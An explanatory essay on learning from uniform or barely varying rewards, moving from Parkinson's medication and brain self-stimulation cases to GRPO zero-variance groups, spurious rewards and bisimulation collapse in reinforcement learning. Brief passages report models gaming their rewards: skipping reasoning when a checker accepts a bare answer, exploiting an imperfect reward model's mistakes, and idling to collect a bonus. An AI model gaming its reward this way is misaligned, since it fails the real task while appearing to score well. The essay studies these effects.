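People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons, and many take drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly, 2004) compared how these patients learn from good and bad outcomes. Patients saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols and chose one from each. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the other two pairs, the figures were 70% and 30%, and 60% and 40%.

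Frank and colleagues then put the symbols into new pairs. Someone who had learned mainly from being right should reliably choose the 80% symbol, whatever it was paired with, while someone who had learned mainly from being wrong should reliably avoid the 20% symbol. Patients on medication were better at choosing the 80% symbol, and patients off medication were better at avoiding the 20% symbol.

Frank and colleagues suggest that medication prevents the dips in dopamine that normally follow a bad outcome. Similarly, Steinberg's rats received a burst of dopamine when their sugar was missing. Both cases suggest that extra dopamine could make an animal or person less discerning about failures in particular.

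However, *Spontaneous eye blink rate predicts individual differences in exploration and exploitation* notes that differences in patients' motivation when they choose can explain some effects of medication on this kind of task, so part of the effect may not come from learning. A patient might learn equally well from good and bad outcomes but pay more attention to possible gains while medicated.

Either effect could distort decisions about money. For example, if a slot machine takes £1 on nine plays out of ten and pays £8 on the tenth, the player loses an average of 10p per play. If losses count for only half as much in the player's learning, the machine seems to pay (£8 − £4.50)/10, or 35p per play.

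In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's. About 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with about 7% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

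### What have people with stimulators done?

The clearest human parallels to the rat with a lever come from a few patients with electrodes in their brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Robert Heath described two men who carried stimulators with several buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain. One had narcolepsy, a condition that causes sudden sleep. He mostly pressed the button that stimulated his septal region. He found this pleasant and sexually arousing, and he also used it to stay awake.

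The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button he didn't find especially pleasant. It made him feel he was about to recover a memory, and he grew frustrated when he couldn't. Redish cites Heath's work as evidence that the most reinforcing stimulation isn't always the most enjoyable.

In 1972, Heath described a 24-year-old man he called B-19. The man pressed the button on his stimulator as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's sexual orientation, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute in the laboratory.

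The ethical objections are serious. B-19's homosexuality was not an illness and did not need treating. Many of Heath's other patients had severe schizophrenia, and it is doubtful whether they could freely consent to brain surgery that might cause infections or seizures. The work is also weak as evidence about judgement. Heath studied only a few patients in this way, his own team recorded their behaviour, and the patients' illnesses and drugs could have affected it.

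A later case is more informative because the patient had the electrode for an accepted medical reason. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Stimulation also gave her erotic feelings. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger.

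She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. She apparently saw that the behaviour was harmful and could plan against it, but she couldn't keep to the plan. Her problem seems to have been more a failure to act on her discernment than a loss of it. She was also supplying the reward herself.

A patient with a different electrode showed more restraint. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a 33-year-old man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine from the midbrain. His doctors had implanted them to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He felt happier as they raised the voltage in a test session, but the happiness became overwhelming at the highest setting, and he preferred a lower one.

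Even while very happy, he could compare the settings and recognise that one was too strong. Like the two rats that kept their current within a narrow range, he didn't just want as much as possible. He later asked for a higher voltage to feel a little happier, and his doctors refused. The request alone doesn't show poor judgement, since many people without electrodes would also like to be a little happier. Synofzik and colleagues use the case to ask whether doctors should raise a patient's mood beyond what treatment requires.

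### Does constant stimulation dull the mind?

Deep brain stimulation for depression is a closer match to uniform reward, because the device usually delivers current day and night, whatever the patient does. Some trials have targeted the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where rats work hardest for stimulation. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* reports that in the earliest of these trials, depression scores fell by more than half in six of seven patients.

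*Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression* (Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues, 2019) describes the treatment of 16 patients. Their average score on a standard depression scale fell from about 30 before surgery to 13 over a year of stimulation. Half of the patients first had two months of sham treatment, with the device off, and improved somewhat during that time, so the current can't explain the whole benefit.

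*A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* tracked mood and cognition in six patients. Those who responded felt more energetic and motivated as soon as the surgeons tested the current. Average depression scores fell by 28% during a four-week sham phase and by 43% a week after the real stimulation began. One patient left the study. After a year, four of the remaining five had depression scores more than 70% lower than at the start. Cognitive test scores changed little over the same period.

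This is encouraging, but a study of five or six people could detect only a very large loss. Depression often impairs thinking, so recovery could hide some harm from the stimulation. The patients also moved from severe depression towards ordinary mood, which is far below bliss.

Trials at other brain sites had broadly similar results. In *Neurocognitive Predictors of Response in Treatment Resistant Depression*, 20 patients received stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate, an area involved in mood, for a year. None of the cognitive measures got worse, including those from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to notice that a sorting rule has changed. But everyone knew the stimulation was on, and patients may have done better the second time because they had already taken the tests.

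*Deep brain stimulation in the ALIC-BNST region* followed eight people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After a year, they did better on a test of inhibition and switching, but slightly worse at learning visual and spatial information. Both changes had modest statistical support, and one or two differences may well appear by chance when eight people take a whole set of tests.

Constant current therefore doesn't seem to cause an obvious loss of flexibility at the strengths doctors use. But the patients' feelings still changed with events, so this doesn't show what uniform pleasure would do.

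### Are happy people more flexible or more gullible?

Researchers can also raise people's mood without surgery or drugs, though only slightly. In *Positive Affect Facilitates Creative Problem Solving*, Isen, Daubman and Nowicki (1987) showed people either a comedy film or a neutral one. They then gave each person a candle, matches and a box of drawing pins, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it wouldn't drip on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf. About 75% of those who saw the comedy solved the problem, compared with 20% of those who saw the neutral film.

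Later work suggests a much smaller benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of 25 Years of Mood-Creativity Research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) found that people in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral mood, with a correlation of 0.15. Isen's candle result would correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 for groups of equal size. The benefit came mainly from moods that were lively as well as pleasant, such as joy, so there was less reason to expect calm contentment to help.

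Flexibility can also make people easier to distract. For *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (2004), Gesine Dreisbach and Thomas Goschke asked people to respond to items in one colour and ignore items in another, then changed the rule. Seeing pleasant pictures made the switch easier when people had to respond to a new colour and ignore the old one, but harder when the new colour was the one to ignore. A good mood seemed to draw attention towards whatever was new, whether or not it was relevant.

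In *On Being Happy and Gullible* (2008), Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East used films to make people happy, sad or neutral, then showed them interviews with people who denied a theft, some of whom were lying. Happy viewers were more trusting, while sad viewers were more sceptical and better at catching liars.

However, a more sceptical viewer is not necessarily better at telling liars from honest people. Suppose she judges ten of each, and accuses six of the liars and three of the honest people. If she becomes more suspicious and accuses eight liars and five honest people, she catches more liars but still judges only 13 of the 20 people correctly. A good test of the effect of mood therefore has to count false accusations as well as liars caught. Forgas and his collaborators did much of the research on happiness and gullibility, so independent replications would be especially useful.

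Happy people may be able to judge carefully but see less need to. In *Happiness and Stereotypic Thinking in Social Judgment* (1994), Bodenhausen, Kramer and Süsser asked students to decide whether someone was guilty of misconduct. Happy students relied more than other students on stereotypes about the accused person's group. But this difference disappeared when the experimenters told students they would have to account for their decisions, which would be unlikely if happiness had caused a lasting loss of ability.

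These experiments compare people who feel somewhat better than usual for a few minutes with people who don't. Because the good mood is temporary and participants can probably notice it fading, the experiments provide little evidence about Pearce's graded bliss, in which high mood would be normal.

### Why is mania not a clean test?

Mania combines very high mood with bad judgement. During a manic episode, which typically lasts a week or more, people may spend their savings, take sexual risks or start businesses that have no chance of success, and they often feel certain that they are right.

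People with mania also show worse judgement in the laboratory. In *Decision-Making Cognition in Mania and Depression*, Murphy and colleagues (2001) showed patients ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a token hidden under one of them. The patients guessed the colour of that box and bet points on their answer. If seven boxes are red, red is the better guess. Patients with mania chose the less likely colour more often than healthy people did, and those with more severe symptoms did worse.

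Euphoria may not explain these poor decisions, because mania changes much else at the same time. People sleep very little, their thoughts race, almost anything can distract them, and some have delusions. Any of these could impair a decision about red and blue boxes, and so could the sedating drugs used to treat the episode. Some people with mania are mainly irritable instead of happy, yet they too make reckless choices.

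Some of the difficulty also remains after the high mood has gone. *A Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Deficits in Euthymic Patients with Bipolar Disorder* (Robinson et al., 2006) combined studies of people with bipolar disorder whose mood was normal when they were tested. They still did worse than healthy people on tests of verbal memory, planning and switching between tasks. Elevated mood during testing can't explain their low scores, although earlier episodes might have contributed.

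Adjustable electrodes could separate mood from some of these other causes. A patient like the man in Synofzik's case could take a short reversal test at several voltages on the same day, in random order and without knowing the setting. His illness, medication and previous night's sleep would stay the same. If his choices got worse only at voltages that made him very happy, that would be better evidence than mania provides that intense happiness impairs judgement. However, the current might also affect judgement independently of his mood.

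## What can an artificial agent learn from rewards that hardly differ?

Researchers who train a computer program can change its reward and nothing else, which is hard to do with a person's mood. They can make the reward exactly the same for everything the program does. They can also work out in advance what the program should learn.

### What does a constant reward teach?

Suppose a program plays a game that always lasts ten steps and gets a reward of 1 at each step. Every policy earns 10, so no policy is better than any other. (If the program could prolong the game, it would have a reason to, like the earlier one that idled to collect a bonus.)

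Many programs learn by a method called policy gradient. The program tries an action, and the method adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that action more or less likely, depending on the reward. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the average adjustment is

average update = sum over all actions of π(a) × reward × ∇log π(a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate at which something changes as each internal number changes. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), the two π(a) terms cancel. If every action has the same reward c, this leaves

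average update = c × (sum of ∇π(a)) = c × ∇(sum of π(a)) = c × ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1, so no adjustment can change their total. The same proof applies to a task with many steps if a stands for a whole sequence of actions and c for the total reward.

Suppose a program chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and one internal number sets its preference for A. If the reward is always 1, choosing A raises this number by 0.2 and choosing B lowers it by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

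However, individual updates are not zero. A program that happened to choose A ten times in a row would drift towards A, although A is no better than B. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from each reward prevents this, because every advantage is then zero.

### How often do all the answers get the same mark?

Researchers don't usually give a language model a constant reward on purpose, but a common training method often produces one by accident. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a checking program marks each one. In mathematics, the mark is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then compares the answers with each other:

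advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

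If all eight answers get the same mark, whether they are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Researchers call such a set of answers a zero-variance group.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give a formula for how often this happens. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. So

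chance of a zero-variance group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Success rates of 0.1 and 0.01 give the same figures as 0.9 and 0.99, since the formula is symmetric in success and failure. Writing more answers helps, but at a success rate of 0.99, even a set of 64 answers will contain no mistake about half the time.

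Zero-variance groups, in which every answer receives the same reward, are common in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined a training run on MATH, a collection of competition math problems, with eight answers per prompt. They found zero-variance groups in 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps, with the share rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% near the end. The model wrote over 46 million tokens (words or parts of words) in groups that gave it no information about which answers were better.

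The rise can result from successful training. When a model's success rate on a problem improves from 90% to 99%, the share of zero-variance groups rises from 43% to 92%. Successful training therefore gradually removes the differences in reward that it depends on, much as a correct prediction removes the prediction error.

### Is a tiny difference enough?

Suppose a grader gives four of eight answers a reward of 0.990 and the other four 0.991. The mean is 0.9905 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If the rewards were 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would be the same. GRPO removes the level of the rewards and the size of the gaps between them, apart from the effect of the tiny number added to the standard deviation.

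In principle, a program could learn well from something like David Pearce's graded bliss if the grader could measure small differences precisely. But GRPO magnifies the grader's errors as much as real differences in quality.

Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.001, and the grader makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each. The grader will rank the worse answer higher about 47% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If the difference were 1, errors of this size would almost never reverse the order. GRPO can also produce large advantages from noise alone when equally good answers get slightly different marks by chance.

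This problem affected the training of a very large model at the online shopping company Shopee. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) reports that some graders were unreliable for answers close to the group's mean. A slightly better answer could fall below the mean, and training could then make the model less likely to produce it. The team replaced the grader with one that reasoned about each answer and judged it better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer.

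A reward can also be accurate by its own standard and still reinforce the wrong behavior. If only one of eight answers is right, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.65, so training strongly reinforces it even if it was a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on a single hard geometry problem. The checker gave full marks for the correct answer, 40, even when the model wrote the number without any reasoning.

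Over 58 training steps, the average length of the model's answers fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on a test of 500 mathematics problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The model had a strong contrast between right and wrong answers to learn from, but it learned to skip the working. Training on one badly chosen problem can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where thousands of problems affect the model in different ways.

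### Why can an accurate grader be a poor teacher?

Some training methods don't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so small differences in reward lead to small updates. For these methods, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the average update for any prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on the network. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100, and if the reward is uniform, the limit is zero.

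This limit doesn't depend on the average reward. A model whose answers are all equally bad learns no more from its rewards than one whose answers are all equally good, even though it has much more to learn.

Razin and colleagues examined seven language tasks and found that three had many prompts for which a model's outputs earned nearly the same reward. In one of the three, the models they trained were supposed to answer questions about a story but often continued the text instead, so nearly everything the models wrote earned the same low reward.

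To test whether the models had failed to try enough different answers, the researchers used tasks with only a few possible answers, such as naming the digit in a picture. They calculated the average update exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The models still learned very slowly when all the answers they were likely to give had the same low reward. But when the researchers showed them the correct answers instead of scoring their guesses, the models learned quickly.

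In a simplified version of the mathematics, the time needed to learn from rewards grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, while the time needed to learn from correct examples grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 0.01, and ignoring constants, learning from rewards takes at least 10,000 units of time and learning from correct examples takes about 5.

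The same reasoning applies to reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. But suppose one model scores three answers, listed from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The first is perfectly accurate, but the second gives a much clearer signal to avoid the worst answer, even though it misorders one pair.

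Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested whether this matters in practice. They used one highly rated reward model to stand in for real human preferences. They trained five less accurate reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by squeezing the first model's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same overall scale and used each reward model to train copies of the same language model.

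The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of just 0.111. The five imitations ranked 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, and their variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. The language model improved much more slowly with the squeezed model than with the imitations, even when the researchers measured its progress by the original preferences.

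During the first couple of passes through the training data, an imitation even worked better than the original reward model. With longer training, however, progress levelled off sooner under the imitations than under the original, and performance could decline as the language model learned to exploit the imitations' mistakes.

Across these few reward models, the correlation with early improvement was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance led to the largest gain in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, the answers didn't improve to match. To be useful for training, a reward model needs to give answers sufficiently different scores and rank them correctly.

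The training method in the main experiment compares each answer with the others in its group but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would cancel the effect of shrinking every reward difference by the same proportion, so it might suffer less from this weakness.

How much contrast a reward model provides also depends on the agent being trained. If it gives 1 for an elegant proof and 0 for anything else, a strong agent will sometimes get 1 and sometimes 0, while a beginner will always get 0. The same rule can therefore give informative rewards to one agent and uniform rewards to another. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained.

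### Can random rewards improve a model?

Random rewards vary but carry no information about which answers are right. If a program gives each answer 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, most groups contain both rewards, and the advantages are as large as in real training. But averaged over the coin tosses, every answer gets the same reward, so the average update should be zero by the same argument as for a constant reward.

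Yet Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards, which had nothing to do with a model's answers, could greatly improve its test scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, almost three quarters of the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards.

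Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Since the random marks were equally uninformative for every model, this suggests that the improvement came from something already in the Qwen model or its training data.

One explanation involves clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. Suppose the rule blocks further increases once a probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach this limit, because a rise of about 11% would take it to 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore limits some of the random increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and the model may end up writing more of what it was already likely to write. The Qwen model already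 tended to reason in the style of computer code, and doing so more often may have helped it solve problems.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect of clipped training with random rewards as a change in the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. If a model usually reasons well but sometimes takes a poor approach, making its choices less varied could raise its score without teaching it anything new. The same change could leave a weaker model stuck with a poor approach.

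Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards switch the Qwen model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

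Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work suggesting that clipping is too weak to cause the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The experiments are hard to compare because they used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to prompt format, so part of an apparent gain could come from a prompt that lowered the starting score.

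*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader account, in which an instruction to solve a mathematics problem can bring out useful behaviour that a model already has, and some of the random updates then happen to strengthen it. In one experiment, two models trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another, a model trained on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether the instruction came with them.

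In all of these explanations, the useful information comes from somewhere other than the reward. A rise in test scores therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward has taught a model to tell good answers from bad ones. The effect also requires the rewards to vary. If every answer got a 1, GRPO's advantages would all be zero, and clipping would have no random updates to distort.

### How do researchers restore the contrast?

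The simplest remedy is to discard zero-variance groups and try other prompts until there are enough groups with mixed marks. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but the model still uses computation to write their answers. If 58.77% of groups had no variance, as in Yu's run, a model would have to write about 2.4 groups of answers for every one it could use.

Shopee's team thought this required too much computation for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They instead removed problems that smaller models already solved consistently, and had their model write more answers to each prompt, which reduced the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%. They also added penalties for answers that were too long or repetitive. After these changes, about 5% of groups still had no variance.

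Choosing better prompts before the model writes anything takes less computation. Mahrooghi and colleagues showed that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the largest possible update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This quantity is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.3 at 90% and about 0.1 at 99%. Problems of medium difficulty should therefore teach the most, although what a model learns also depends on how its right and wrong answers differ.

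Researchers trained a small language model to predict which problems would produce the most varied rewards, and used it to choose training problems for five larger models. On a collection of more than 3 million problems, all five did 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points better than with ordinary GRPO. They also reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28–64% fewer training steps. The hardware comparison was fair because both methods used eight processors, and the new method ran the small model on one of its eight.

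Other results support avoiding very easy and very hard problems, but the benefit can be small. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, two Qwen models trained only on medium-difficulty problems scored 0.5 and 1 point higher on average than models trained on the full set. Training only on problems that the models had failed in all eight attempts lowered the averages by about 6 and 11 points.

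A model can also compare its present rewards with past ones. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts prompts into clusters of similar problems and keeps a running average of the rewards in each. It mixes this history with the mean and variance of the current group, giving the history more weight when it is more reliable.

Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are right, but similar prompts have had a success rate of 40%. If the history and the current group have equal weight, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The variance is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.12, so the standard deviation is about 0.346. Each answer then has an advantage of 0.3/0.346, or about 0.87, whereas ordinary GRPO would give each one zero.

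With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 51.7 on mathematics tests, compared with 45.5 for ordinary GRPO. It also did better on tests of science and general knowledge. However, the method can't be used to teach the model which of eight right answers is best, because it gives them all the same advantage. It also requires past rewards to have varied. If every answer to every prompt had always earned 1, the historical average would also be 1, and the advantages would return to zero.

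None of these methods helps much if a model never gets anything right. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a puzzle in which a small Qwen model had to find a path through a star-shaped network. Ten branches led out from the centre, each ten points long, and only one ended at the target. The model failed every time, so its reward was always 0.

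The researchers tried ordinary training and three more elaborate methods, and all four failed. Two of the methods rewarded individual steps according to whether they made eventual success more likely. But if the model never succeeds from any position, no step earns more reward than another. When the researchers used a stronger model to judge the steps, about half of the steps had non-zero advantages, but the model being trained still didn't learn. Its answers often broke down into repeated characters, perhaps because the steps that the stronger model rated highly didn't suit the weaker one.

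Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points each, solved the problem. The model learned the easier version first and then the harder one, with no change to the training method. Two other kinds of easy puzzle did not help. After practising on puzzles with only two branches, the model often gave up on harder puzzles after trying two branches. After practising on puzzles with branches only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it earned about half of the available reward and never solved the hard puzzles.

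Training on correct examples can also create the first differences in reward. On the story task, Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that training on rewards alone reached an average reward of 0.10, while training on correct answers first and then on rewards reached 0.54. Larger updates and more random answers didn't help. For some tasks, examples from only 1% of the prompts brought the final reward to 96% of what the full set achieved.

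Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a similar method for problems at the edge of a model's ability. They let each model try every problem up to 256 times, then gave it worked solutions to ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it. They then trained the model with rewards. They went through the whole process three times.

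On average, the proportion of test problems that the models could solve at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary training. The extra information came from the worked solutions, but with it the models could earn different rewards for different answers and so keep learning from those rewards.

### Does a model lose ability when it stops learning?

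When an agent stops learning, it has not necessarily lost any ability. The pigeons, for example, recovered once their correct choices had different outcomes. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and every answer in a group earns 1, the reward does not change that success rate. A period without learning can also be misleading, since the same model learned the hard version of the star puzzles once it had suitable practice.

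However, changing a firmly established answer can be slow. Suppose a model gives answer X 99% of the time and answer Y 1% of the time, and the researchers change the marking so that only Y is right. Then 92% of groups of eight answers contain only wrong ones, and the model learns nothing from them. About one group in 13 contains a Y. If the model had given Y only once in 10,000 answers, about one group in 1,250 would contain a Y.

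This resembles the difficulty that some of García-Brito's rats had when the safe square changed, but the model's strong preference for X came from earlier training with clear contrast, not from uniform reward. If the model had started with an even split between X and Y and received the same reward for both, GRPO would have left the split unchanged. Nearly every group would then have contained both answers, so the model could have started learning as soon as the marks differed.

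Uniform reward can reverse earlier training in another way, because standard GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. In ordinary training, the penalty discourages large changes that bring little extra reward.

Suppose a model starts with equal chances of giving a right and a wrong answer, and training raises its success rate to 80%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward rises by 0.3. The KL divergence from its starting point is about 0.19. A typical penalty multiplies this by 0.001, giving about 0.0002, which is far smaller than the gain in reward.

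If the checker then gives every answer 1, correct answers no longer earn extra reward, but the penalty remains. The best policy is now the starting one, which has a success rate of 50%. The pull towards it is weak and might take a long time to have much effect, but the reward doesn't oppose it. A model that hasn't yet moved from its starting point would stay there, because its penalty is already at the minimum.

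*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a test close to this second case. Researchers had a small Qwen model attempt mathematics problems 512 times each and selected 190 that it always got right or always got wrong. When they trained the model on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated, so the updates mainly kept the model close to its starting point.

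Researchers could test whether the penalty can undo learning by first training a model successfully, then giving it uniform rewards with and without the penalty. If only the penalised model returned to its old answers, the penalty would have caused the reversal, not uniform reward alone. In most real training, each update combines zero-variance groups with prompts whose answers earned different rewards, so the model still gets some information about which changes to keep.

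## Can uniform rewards damage what a network already represents?

A model that stops learning from its rewards can keep the skills it already has. But uniform reward could do lasting harm if it made a neural network give different situations the same features. Features are the list of numbers a network computes from a situation before it chooses an action. If two situations have the same features, the later parts of the network can't treat them differently.

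The risk depends on how the network learns. GRPO compares the rewards of answers in a group, so if they are all the same, the reward doesn't change the network. Other methods train a network to predict the value of each situation. Suppose such a network has learned that one situation is worth 10 and another is worth 2, and the reward then becomes 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, both are now worth 10, so training on its prediction errors will push the network to give them the same value. It could do this by changing only its final layer, or it could also lose the features that distinguished the two situations.

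### When do two situations count as the same?

Some researchers deliberately train networks to merge situations that don't matter for a task. A robot that pours coffee, for example, can treat two mugs with slightly different patterns as the same. To decide what to merge, these researchers use bisimulation distance, which is small when two situations, or states, give similar rewards and lead to similar states:

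distance between s and t = |reward in s − reward in t| + γ × distance between the states that follow

The rewards are averages under the agent's current policy. If the next state depends on chance, the last term uses the matching of possible next states that gives the smallest average distance.

Suppose two corridors both give a reward of 0, but one leads to a room that gives 1 at every step and the other to a room that always gives 0. If γ is 0.9, the distance between the rooms is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The distance between the corridors is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so they count as very different even though their immediate rewards are the same.

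If the reward is constant everywhere, the first term is always zero. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. Every distance is then γ times a distance of at most D, so D is at most γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be zero. A network that matches these distances perfectly would give every state the same features.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved more generally that the largest distance is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward. If γ is 0.9 and the largest difference in reward is 0.01, no distance can exceed 0.1.

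This fits the earlier result about graded bliss. If every reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, every distance between states is multiplied by a, and b has no effect. States therefore stay distinct however high the rewards are, unless a is so small that the network can't register the differences.

Merging states does no harm while the reward stays constant, because every choice earns the same reward. It becomes a problem if the reward changes. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that features based on bisimulation mainly capture whatever the reward depends on. They therefore suit a known task better than one that may change.

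The same problem can arise when rewards differ but the agent hasn't found the difference yet. If a maze has one prize and the agent never reaches it, every reward under its current policy is 0. Training then favors merging the network's representations of places that the agent needs to tell apart to find the prize.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out another weakness, which comes from averaging the rewards in each state. Suppose both actions give 0.5 in one state, while in a second state one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. If the agent chooses at random, both states average 0.5, so the formula gives a reward difference of zero, although the choice matters only in the second state. The paper proposes comparing the rewards of individual actions, which gives an average difference of 0.5. But this difference would also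 be zero if every action in every state earned the same reward.

### Do networks trained this way really collapse?

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested an existing method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, which trains a network's features to match bisimulation distances. In a task where an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, they cut the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. Deep Bisimulation for Control did badly, while a standard method that doesn't use bisimulation solved the task. When they added enough irrelevant random numbers to the observations, the standard method failed too.

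However, the features in the pole task grew out of control instead of shrinking together. The experiment is good evidence that rare rewards make the method unreliable, but weaker evidence that they make it merge states.

The researchers' remedy had three parts:

- They limited the size of the features, which stopped the runaway growth.
- They gave the agent an extra reward when it failed to predict what would happen next, so that its rewards differed even when the task gave it nothing.
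- They trained the network to work out which action had led from one state to the next, which it can't do if all states have the same features.

With the first two parts, the agent could solve the pole task despite the irrelevant numbers. In another task, a car had to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Every version without the extra reward stayed near zero, and the extra reward worked only with the limit on feature size. Adding the third part made learning faster and steadier.

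The extra reward might not help for long if the task's own reward never varied. It would shrink as the agent became better at predicting its surroundings, and the contrast would fade. Working out the action would still require different features, because it doesn't depend on reward.

Later work treats the problem as unsolved. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists collapse as a weakness of this approach, especially when rewards are rare or nearly constant. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call earlier remedies unstable and replace the actual rewards in the formula with predicted rewards that include some random variation.

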